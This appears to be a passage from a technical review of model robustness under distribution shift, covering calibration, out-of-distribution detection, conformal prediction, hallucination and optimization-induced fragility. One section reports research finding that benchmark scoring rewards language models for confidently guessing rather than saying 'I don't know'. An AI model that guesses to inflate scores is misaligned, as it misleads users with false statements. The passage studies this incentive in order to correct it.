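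*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that several tasks may compete for one person's attention. If someone supervises ten agents and can answer only four questions an hour, each question may delay a more important one. This makes $c$ higher than it would be for a single agent, so the agent has more reason to search for the information before asking. An agent can also do other work while it waits for an answer. In the coding tests of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking, and got nearly as much information from about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

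### When ambiguity and shift combine

A shift in the data can lower a model's measured accuracy by making ambiguous inputs more common, even if the model is no worse at what it learned. Imagine two radiologists who agree on every clear scan but give opposite answers on half of the borderline ones. At one hospital, 5% of scans are borderline, so the two disagree on 2.5% of all scans. At another, 30% are borderline, so they disagree on 15%. If a model copies the first radiologist perfectly and the second grades it, its accuracy is 97.5% at the first hospital and 85% at the second. This is a covariate shift because the mix of scans differs between the hospitals, but each radiologist would still give any particular scan the same answer.

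*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) calls this a gating effect, because the mix of inputs determines how much of the disagreement is visible. The paper measures differences with the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

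In one simulation, two artificial labelers drew the line between two classes at different points, and the researchers moved a bell-shaped distribution of inputs past both lines. Each move changed the input distribution by the same distance, about 0.38. But the distance between the distributions of inputs and labels together rose sharply when most inputs fell between the two lines. Two input shifts of the same size can therefore cause very different numbers of disputed answers.

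They also prove limits on the combined effect. Let $s$ be the largest distance between the input distributions, $d$ the largest average disagreement between two labelers in any one place, and $m$ their largest disagreement on any single input. The greatest total distance $T$ between any two combinations of place and labeler satisfies

$$\max(s, d) \;\le\; T \;\le\; s + \min\bigl(d,\,(1-s)\,m\bigr)$$

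For the two hospitals, $s$ is 0.25 if the scans differ only in the share of borderline cases, $d$ is 0.15 and $m$ is 1, so the total $T$ is between 0.25 and 0.40. Apart from error due to limited training data, $T$ is also an upper limit on how far a model's error in new conditions can exceed the best possible error in the old ones. The limit is loose in this example. For a model that makes no errors by the first radiologist's standards at the first hospital, the limit allows an error of up to 40% after the change, but the model's error is 15% if the second radiologist grades it at the second hospital.

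Disagreement between radiologists also sets a minimum error rate for a model. On a disputed scan, a yes-or-no answer can match only one of the two radiologists, so the model's error averaged over both is at least half their rate of disagreement. That minimum is 1.25% at the first hospital and 7.5% at the second.

These results are mathematical, and Venkatesh and colleagues tested them only on artificial data. Their method also requires a developer to list the plausible labelers and conditions in advance. But it suggests a practical check when accuracy seems to fall outside training conditions. Before blaming the model, a developer can have several people label the same sample of new cases and measure how often they disagree. With ten labelers, about 375 cases are enough to estimate the largest disagreement between any two of them to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Distinguishing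 the two hospitals requires an estimate within 2.5 points, so by the same formula two radiologists would need to label about 2,950 scans.

If radiologists disagree no more than before, the new cases are probably unfamiliar to the model, and training it on examples from the new hospital may help. If they disagree much more, they may need clearer criteria for borderline scans, or a second test to settle them.

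## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A hospital can't have several radiologists check every scan. It could have them check only the scans its model is likely to get wrong, but it would need a measurable way to identify those scans. The obvious candidate is the confidence score the model outputs with each answer.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The table shows an invented model that is perfectly calibrated on familiar data. In new conditions it becomes less accurate, but its stated confidence stays the same.

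| Stated confidence | Share of answers | Right on familiar data | Right in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| 80% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| 95% | 50% | 95% | 70% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error. It groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_s - \text{conf}_s\bigr|$$

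Here $n_s$ is the number of answers in group $s$ and $n$ is the total. The invented model has an error of zero on familiar data and 21.5 percentage points in new conditions. A model can have a low error without its confidence being useful. One that reported 83.5% for every answer would also have an error of zero on the familiar data, but nobody could use its confidence to choose which answers to check.

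In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large-scale test of calibration under shift. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of damage at five strengths each. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the damage increased.

Temperature scaling, one of the methods compared, is a standard correction that rescales a finished network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-back familiar data. It worked well on undamaged and slightly damaged pictures, but its calibration error rose sharply as the damage grew. This makes sense, since the correction is a fixed number chosen to fit the familiar data.

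Ensembles were the most accurate and best calibrated under heavy damage. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starts. These networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their copies of ResNet-50, which lowers the average confidence. If one network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, and another gives the reverse, the average is 50% for each. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, but five gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not help with medium or heavy damage, so the ensemble's greater size doesn't explain its advantage.

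In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the method with the lowest accuracy on normal digits gave the best probabilities when the researchers rotated or moved the digits a long way. This is weak evidence of a general conflict between accuracy and calibration, because it comes from one method on one simple data set. The researchers also tested the digit networks on pictures of letters, and most methods classified the letters as digits with high confidence.

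### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can try to catch inputs like those letters before anyone relies on the model's answer. It gives each input a score, which should be higher for familiar inputs. The simplest score is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Other detectors measure how close the input's features inside the network are to those of training examples. An engineer sets a threshold, and the system flags any input that scores below it.

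Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs through. The detector raises 45 false alarms. If 60 of the unfamiliar inputs score above the threshold, it misses those and catches the other 40. A stricter threshold that let only 80% of familiar inputs through would raise 180 false alarms and might miss 35 unfamiliar inputs. Avoiding those 25 misses would add 135 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 5.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, as it did for the sepsis model.

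In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that use a model's confidence to flag unfamiliar inputs, using 14 image models. When set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, the detectors missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

One explanation is that training a classifier to tell known categories apart doesn't require it to learn the features needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs may label an airplane "dog" with high confidence, although it looks nothing like a dog, because it happens to share some feature that distinguishes dogs from cats. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence or features don't measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data. The first kind measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label applies, and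 the second measures whether the input's features are unusual.

A system's confidence can be low on familiar data and high on unfamiliar data, so it is an unreliable way to tell them apart. Many ImageNet photographs are familiar but ambiguous, because they show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Confidence separated these from unfamiliar photographs with an AUC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. On pictures of striped textures, which were unfamiliar, every confidence-based detector did about as well as chance. Detectors that use a network's features can also fail. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a feature-based detector had an AUC of 0.537, because the features of dogs and cats largely overlapped.

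The language experiment is less convincing. A model classified the relationship between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy, but it also classified over 90% of the inputs from two other collections as familiar. However, one of these collections uses the same task and labels, so the model may have answered many of its inputs correctly, and those answers would not have needed a warning.

The usual remedies have problems of their own:

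- Ensembles rely on disagreement between networks, which shrinks as the networks get more familiar training data, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar.
- A "none of these" class works only for inputs like the examples in it. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "none of these", correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice.
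- Developers can train a network to be uncertain on a sample of unfamiliar pictures. This improved detection on most tests, but accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes fell by more than 10%.
- Larger models with more training data do better, but progress is slow on unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. Their examples show that a model can classify well but detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. Even so, a detector that catches 40% of unfamiliar inputs may prevent some errors.

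*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with familiar ones, roughly because any finite set of examples leaves gaps that could belong to either. Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all familiar inputs. Whether this helps in practice depends on how the detector measures distance. In the network that had never seen dogs, for example, the features of dogs were not far from those of cats.

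### Does accuracy improve detection?

Many researchers have assumed that a more accurate classifier will also be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested this assumption on 56 ResNet-50 networks that were trained on ImageNet and differed only in their training recipes. The study combined each network with 21 detectors and tested them on eight sets of unfamiliar images.

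Rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Among networks up to the 76.19% accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe, detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.082, and across all the networks it was 0.04.

The decline is very weak. With a correlation of −0.082, the ranking by accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranking by detection. The correlation is statistically significant by the usual test, but apparently only because the analysis pools the results of many detectors on each network, which are not independent. The earlier rise may reflect adversarial training rather than accuracy itself, because most of the less accurate networks had been trained with this method, which uses deliberately altered images and lowers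 ordinary accuracy.

The decline was pronounced for some detectors and absent for one. Krumpl and colleagues attribute it to newer training recipes, such as those using mixup, which blends pictures. These recipes narrow the range of a network's highest scores and make familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Several leading detectors worked best on networks trained with the original recipe, which their developers had probably used for testing. Engineers should therefore test a detector on the model it will monitor. The study measured detection, and the recipes differ in more than the accuracy they produce, so it doesn't show that raising accuracy on one kind of data lowers it on another.

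It also shows that detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different tasks. The network's highest probability separated right from wrong answers on familiar images with an AUC of 0.85. A detector called GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, did no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers. Yet it separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUC of about 0.90, whether or not the network had classified the familiar ones correctly. A hospital might use GRAM to reject pictures that aren't ultrasounds, but it would need another method to find doubtful diagnoses.

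### Selective and conformal prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, either declining to answer or handing the case to a person. If the invented model from the first table answers only at 95% confidence, it answers half the cases and gets 5% of those wrong. In new conditions it still answers half the cases but gets 30% of those wrong. That is lower than the 38% error rate it would have if it answered every case, but six times the rate a user would expect.

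Engineers can put statistical bounds on the error rate of a model that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose they fix the threshold in advance and test the model on 1,000 new cases. If it answers 500 and gets 25 of those wrong, they can be 95% confident that its true error rate on the cases it answers is between about 3% and 7%. These bounds apply only to future cases from the same source as the test cases.

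Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of abstaining, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. To get a 90% guarantee, an engineer can hold back 999 labelled examples from training and give each a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. The 900th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%, so a picture with probabilities of 55% for "cat", 35% for "dog" and 10% for "fox" would get the set "cat or dog".

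The proof is short. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct answer. In general, with $n$ held-back examples, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{set contains the right answer}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

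if the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. It requires that every order of the old and new examples be equally likely, a condition called exchangeability. It also holds only on average over inputs. If 80% of scans are clear and 20% are borderline, the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of the clear ones and only 70% of the borderline ones.

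Shift breaks the guarantee because a new example's score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the held-back scores. If the model gives the correct answer a probability below the 30% cutoff in a quarter of new cases, the sets contain it only 75% of the time. The sets don't necessarily get larger, since a confidently wrong model can produce a set containing only one wrong answer. If only the mix of inputs has changed, and engineers know how it changed, they can restore the guarantee by giving some held-back examples more weight. For inputs unlike any held-back example, they need to label new data.

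### Ranges of probabilities

Another approach gives a range for each probability, such as a 50 to 70% chance of cancer. The resulting set of plausible distributions is called a credal set, and it should get wider as the data become less familiar. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) tested this on damaged pictures of blood cells. It measured width as the gap between the upper and lower probability, averaged over the possible answers. As the damage increased, accuracy fell considerably, but the sets from existing methods became only slightly wider, so a doctor who relied on the width would have had little warning that errors were becoming more common.

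Löhr and colleagues blame the usual practice of deriving the range from disagreement among models trained on the same data. Their method instead counts the training examples with features close to those of the new input, giving closer examples more weight. If this weighted count halves, the allowed distance from the best estimate doubles. The resulting ranges became much wider as accuracy fell.

The researchers ran this comparison themselves, and the method's advantage was smaller at detecting unfamiliar images. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUC was about one to two points above the best existing method on each of four test sets. The method depends on the network's features, so it could fail on inputs like the dogs that resembled cats. Its ranges have no formal guarantee, unlike conformal sets.

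### Estimating accuracy without labels

Before using a model at a new hospital, engineers may want to know its overall accuracy there but have only scans from the hospital, without diagnoses. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that engineers can sometimes estimate this accuracy from the agreement between models. Agreement is the share of inputs to which two models give the same answer, so measuring it requires no labels such as diagnoses.

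The researchers plotted agreement on new data against agreement on familiar data for many pairs of neural networks. On a suitably stretched scale, the points often fell close to a straight line. Where they did, the networks' accuracies fell close to nearly the same line. An engineer can therefore fit the line to the agreement figures and use it to estimate accuracy:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

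Here $A$ is accuracy, $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the agreement line, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. On one collection of satellite images, $a$ was 0.954 and $b$ was −0.121. For a model with 70% accuracy on familiar images, the agreement line predicts about 65% on new ones. The line through the actual accuracies gives about 63%.

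On eight data sets where the pattern held, a refined version of the method was off by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on average. It was off by about five points on tissue samples from different hospitals and on wildlife photographs from different cameras. In both cases, agreement did not form a clear line, so an engineer could have seen without labels that the estimate was unreliable.

Agreement is a poor sign of accuracy when models make the same mistakes. If every network uses the background to classify birds, they will all mistake a land bird over water for a water bird. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 data sets. For each data set, it compared the predicted ranking of the models with the actual one.

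| Data set | What changes | Rank correlation, agreement method | Methods of the ten with a correlation above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage | 0.99 | 9 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Time and region | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam (wildlife) | Camera location | 0.51 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 0.47 | 1 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Patient group | −0.53 | 1 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Hospital | −0.64 | 2 |

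On the last two data sets, the agreement method tended to rank worse models above better ones. This can happen even with an average error of about five points, as on tissue samples, because small errors can reverse the order of models with similar accuracy. For differences between groups of people or backgrounds, Yu and colleagues mainly blame misleading cues. The failure disappeared when they divided another collection by category, which left no strong misleading cue. The methods therefore work best on artificial damage, which earlier researchers had most often used to test them, and worst on some of the shifts that matter in medicine.

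### Credit for "I don't know"

Language models can answer "I don't know", but they often guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible false statements are called hallucinations.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from false ones. Suppose someone uses the model's own probabilities to sort a mixture that is half valid and half false. The share of false statements the model produces then satisfies

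$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the error rate in sorting, $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which should be small after pretraining. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right date, so the fraction is tiny. If sorting fails 10% of the time, nearly 20% of the model's statements will be false.

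Birthdays are especially hard because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier reached a similar result for models that couldn't answer "I don't know". A model could avoid false statements by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate the training text very badly.

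Later training, such as reinforcement learning, could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Most tests give no credit for a clarifying question either. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One abstains on those 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, and on average scores 76 and makes 24 false statements. A developer who optimizes for accuracy will prefer the second. Optimization here makes the model worse by increasing its false statements, not by lowering its accuracy on new data.

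The paper recommends changing how the main tests score answers, because a few extra tests for hallucination would carry too little weight. If a model lost one point for each wrong answer, the abstaining model would still score 70 and the guessing model would score 52. Under that scoring, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

The argument shows what tests reward, but not why any particular model guesses. The same objection applies to clarifying questions. The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the use. A wrong drug dose can kill, whereas someone looking for ideas may prefer a weak guess to none, so a single scoring rule will make some models too cautious and others not cautious enough.

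A penalty for wrong answers also works only as well as the model is calibrated. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and declining to answer scores zero, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. In new conditions, the hypothetical model from the first table is still 95% confident but is right only 70% of the time, so it would keep answering and lose half a point per answer on average.

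## Why would optimization itself make a system fragile?

Most of the failures described so far could occur even if optimization only neglects conditions outside the training data and does not worsen performance there. To show that optimization itself causes harm, we need to explain how improving a system under expected conditions can make it perform worse under others. Control engineers found an example in the 1970s.

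### A controller with no safety margin

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a machine and sends it corrections, as an autopilot does. By the 1970s, engineers could calculate the best possible controller from a mathematical model of the machine. They specified how strong the random disturbances were and how to weigh errors against the effort of correcting them. The result was a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, in which a filter estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements and a second part turns the estimate into a command.

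No machine matches its model exactly, so a controller needs a safety margin. The gain margin is how far the machine's response to commands can differ from the model before errors start to grow. Researchers had proved that the response could differ by a factor of two for controllers that measure the whole state directly and need no filter. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that the full LQG design, which includes a filter, guarantees no such margin.

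He proved it with a machine whose state is just two numbers. Let $m$ be the machine's actual response divided by the response in the model, so that $m = 1$ if the model is exactly right. The system can be stable only if

$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

where $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ and $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$. Here $q$ is the weight that the engineer puts on errors relative to effort, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the disturbances. If both are 100, the upper limit is about 1.007, so the controller fails if the machine responds 0.7% more strongly than expected. If both are 10,000, a difference of 0.01% is enough. Larger values shrink the margin further, with no lower limit.

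The filter is part of the problem because it uses the model to predict the effect of each command. If the machine responds more strongly than the model predicts, the filter's estimate is wrong and so is the next command. Large values of $q$ and $\sigma$ make both parts of the controller react strongly, which magnifies the error.

Raising $q$ makes the controller keep errors smaller on the modelled machine, but leaves less room for the real machine to differ from the model. The controllers in Doyle's example are fragile because the objective being minimized has no term for errors in the model. Each is exactly optimal for its own settings, so none was optimized further than another, and the example only resembles the third claim, that pushing accuracy up lowers performance elsewhere.

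Doyle's proof is a counterexample, showing that LQG controllers as a class have no guaranteed margin. A particular controller may still have an ample one, and Doyle concluded that engineers must test each design. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) still warn students that such a controller might work very well on the modelled machine but be unstable if the machine's response is 10% weaker or stronger. Doyle suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise, which gives up a little optimality in the hope of a wider margin.

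### Protection against the wrong events

Optimization can also make a design fragile by moving protection from rare events to common ones. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates this with an idealized forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square either holds a tree or is empty. A spark is more likely to land in some areas than in others, and it burns any tree it hits along with every tree connected to that one. The yield is the average share of squares that still have trees afterward.

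In one version, an algorithm planted trees one at a time, always where the next tree would raise the expected yield most. The yield rose above 0.9. Lines of empty squares formed firebreaks, which divided the forest into small patches where sparks were common and large patches where they were rare. Carlson and Doyle call this kind of state highly optimized tolerance. It copes very well with the sparks the designer planned for but is very sensitive to flaws and surprises. A single tree in a firebreak lets fire through to the next patch. If sparks start to land evenly across the grid, they hit the largest patches most often because those cover the most ground.

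A randomly planted forest doesn't have this weakness, since its average yield is the same wherever sparks tend to land. But at high densities, almost all of its trees connect, so one spark burns nearly everything and the yield approaches zero.

The mechanism is easier to see in a simpler model that leaves out the map. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, describe a designer who divides a fixed budget among several kinds of event. In the simplest version, an event of kind $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and causes a loss of $1/r_i$, where $r_i$ is the share of the budget spent on it. (The published formula also subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect the best split here.) The designer wants to minimize

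$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{r_i} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i r_i = 1$$

Suppose that 90% of a town's emergencies are fires, 9% are floods and 1% are earthquakes. Extra budget for event $i$ reduces the expected loss at a rate of $p_i/r_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the event's probability and $r_i$ is its share of the budget. These rates are equal at the best split, because otherwise the town could reduce the loss by moving money from one event to another. Each share is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. The town should spend about 70% of its budget on fires, 22% on floods and 7% on earthquakes, which gives an expected loss of 1.82. Equal shares would give a loss of 3.

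If the probabilities reverse, so that 90% of emergencies are earthquakes and 1% are fires, the specialized split has an expected loss of about 12.6, while equal shares still give 3. Optimizing for the original conditions therefore lowers the loss by 1.2 in those conditions but raises it by 9.6 in the reversed ones. This is a direct example of the third claim, and it requires no adversary. Because the assumed probabilities served as a proxy for the real ones, it is also a simple case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimize it.

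Specializing can still be the right choice. If the town expects the reversed conditions to occur less than 11% of the time, the specialized split has a lower average loss than equal shares.

The harm also depends on the budget being fixed, because optimization does harm in this model only when it takes resources away from something that later matters. If the town doubles its budget and keeps the same proportions, every loss halves. The specialized split then has a loss of 0.91 in the original conditions and 6.3 in the reversed ones. With about 4.2 times the original budget, it does as well in the reversed conditions as equal shares did before, and far better in the original ones. Making a network larger or training it on more data arguably increases its budget, and could then raise accuracy both inside and outside the training conditions.

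The forest model doesn't show whether neural networks have a fixed budget of this kind, and the question remains open. Carlson and Doyle stress that the model isn't a realistic picture of any specific system. They list systems that seem to share its features, such as power grids that withstand most faults but occasionally suffer huge blackouts from a small one. These comparisons are suggestive, but they don't measure what optimization contributed.

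### Giving up a little performance

Newman, Girvan and Farmer argue in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002) that maximizing yield is a problem even if nothing changes after the design is finished. In the optimized two-dimensional forest model, fire sizes follow a power law. Fires at least four times a given size are only about eight times rarer than fires of at least that size, so disasters happen much more often than a bell curve would predict.

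Their alternative is to penalize large losses more heavily. If a fire burns a share $s$ of the forest, the designer values the outcome at

$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the same as maximizing yield. With $\alpha$ below 1, each additional loss counts for more than the last, and with $\alpha$ below 0, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. Newman and colleagues call the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations". On a 128 by 128 grid, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 with $\alpha = -3$ and to 0.888 with $\alpha = -5$, while very large fires became much rarer.

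They also conjecture that such designs would cope better with broken firebreaks and changes in where sparks land, because their largest patches are smaller. They didn't test this, but the town example supports it. The table adds three compromises to the two splits already described. The first minimizes the expected square of the loss, a simple form of risk aversion. The second minimizes the expected loss, assuming a 10% chance that the probabilities reverse. The third averages the specialized split and equal shares.

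| How the town splits its budget | Fires, floods, earthquakes | Loss in original conditions | Loss in reversed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for original conditions | 0.70, 0.22, 0.07 | 1.82 | 12.56 |
| Large losses penalized | 0.59, 0.28, 0.13 | 1.92 | 7.15 |
| Best with a 10% chance of reversal | 0.59, 0.20, 0.21 | 2.02 | 4.81 |
| Average of specialized and equal | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 2.11 | 4.76 |
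| Equal shares | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Averaging the two splits raises the loss by 16% in the original conditions but cuts it by 62% in the reversed conditions. Penalizing large losses raises the loss less in the original conditions and still cuts it by 43% in the reversed ones, even though the town never considered that its probabilities might be wrong.

The town can become more robust while giving up little performance because the expected loss is nearly flat around its minimum. If it moved 5% of its total budget from fires to earthquakes, starting from the specialized split, its loss would rise by only 2% in the original conditions and fall by 39% in the reversed conditions. Conversely, a designer who keeps improving the split for the original conditions gains least from the last few steps, and those steps do the most damage under other conditions. Newman and colleagues caution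 that risk aversion could sacrifice more performance in other models, including the resource model.

The third row of the table is also optimal, for a designer who allowed for reversal. This suggests that the fault lies in what the town optimized for rather than in optimization itself. Allowing for other conditions is difficult in practice because the designer has to think of them first.

### When weak features add up

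An adversary would make things worse for the specialized town by causing only earthquakes, each with a loss of 13.5. Classifiers can face a similar problem. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some data, a classifier can't be both highly accurate and robust to adversarial perturbations, however much training data it has.

Their data have two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, matches the class 95% of the time. The other features are weak. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +0.02 for the first class and −0.02 for the second. The sign of any one weak feature is right just 50.8% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. (The paper uses slightly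 stronger features, which together exceed 99%.)

An adversary who can change each feature by 0.04 can move every weak feature toward the wrong class. Their average for the first class then centres on −0.02 instead of +0.02 and has the right sign only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature is almost unaffected, because 0.04 is tiny compared with the distance between −1 and +1.

| What the classifier uses | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
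|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of weak features only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination of both | 99.2% | about 10% |

The theorem covers every possible classifier for these data. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most $\delta$, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can reach at most 76%.

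In the proof, an adversary reverses the weak features of an input from the first class whose strong feature is right. The input then looks just like an ordinary input from the second class whose strong feature is wrong. Ordinary inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of each class, and a highly accurate classifier has to get most of them right by relying on the weak features. It must then classify the attacked inputs the same way, which gives the wrong answer.

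As in the cow and camel example, the most accurate rule relies on a cue that can reverse, but here reversing it takes a coordinated change. If each of the 10,000 weak features moved by 0.04 in a random direction, the changes would nearly cancel out, and the average would still be about 97.7% accurate. If they all moved by 0.04 toward the +1 class, whatever the input, almost every input would be labeled +1 and accuracy would fall to about 51%. A natural shift could do this if many features had a common cause, such as a new scanner. Accuracy would fall to 2.3% only if the features of each class moved toward the other class. The theorem is therefore about adversaries, and using it to predict failures under natural shift requires a further argument.

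Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the effect in real data. They trained simple linear classifiers to recognize handwritten digits, first using only features that were fairly strongly related to the label and then adding weaker ones. As they added weaker features, ordinary accuracy rose and robustness to attack fell. This bears more directly on the third claim than most evidence does, because the same method produced classifiers that differed mainly in how much weak information they used. They also tried adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs. It could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on digits, but it reduced accuracy when they used the full data sets.

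### Does the conflict exist in real images?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict in image classification. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard collections, defining distance as the largest difference at any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, while attackers in standard experiments change each pixel by at most 0.031. In all four collections, the smallest distance between classes was at least about three times the size of the usual attack, after they set aside a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

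If classes are far enough apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. For example, if every possible cat picture is at least 0.2 from every possible dog picture, a classifier could give each input the label of the closest possible picture. An attacker who moved a cat picture by less than 0.1 would leave it closer to the original than to any dog picture, so the label would not change.

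The data used by Tsipras and colleagues have no such gap between the two classes. The strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features can take any value, so inputs from different classes can be arbitrarily close together. Their theorem also requires an attack large enough to reverse the weak features, whereas the usual attacks on images are small compared with the distance between classes.

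But the proof that a classifier exists doesn't show how to train one. It uses the distance to every possible cat picture, and a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues accept that the classes might come closer in the full population than in the collections. In their own experiments, adversarial training still lowered ordinary accuracy, though by very different amounts:

| Collection | Smallest distance between classes, in multiples of attack size | Ordinary training: accuracy, then under attack | Adversarial training: accuracy, then under attack |
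|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 7 | 99.5%, 86.0% | 99.5%, 98.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3 | 95.9%, 2.7% | 91.7%, 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 93.8%, 0.0% | 83.5%, 43.5% |
| Part of ImageNet | 36 | 93.5%, 7.9% | 90.3%, 82.3% |

Making networks robust barely lowered their accuracy on digits but lowered it by ten points on CIFAR-10. The classes were about equally far apart in both, so the distance between them evidently doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, because the robust CIFAR-10 network was right on 99.8% of its training images and much less often on new ones. Dropout is a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Adding it to adversarial training on house numbers raised ordinary accuracy to 93.1% and accuracy under attack to 57.9%, which suggests that the conflict between the two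 isn't wholly inherent in the data.

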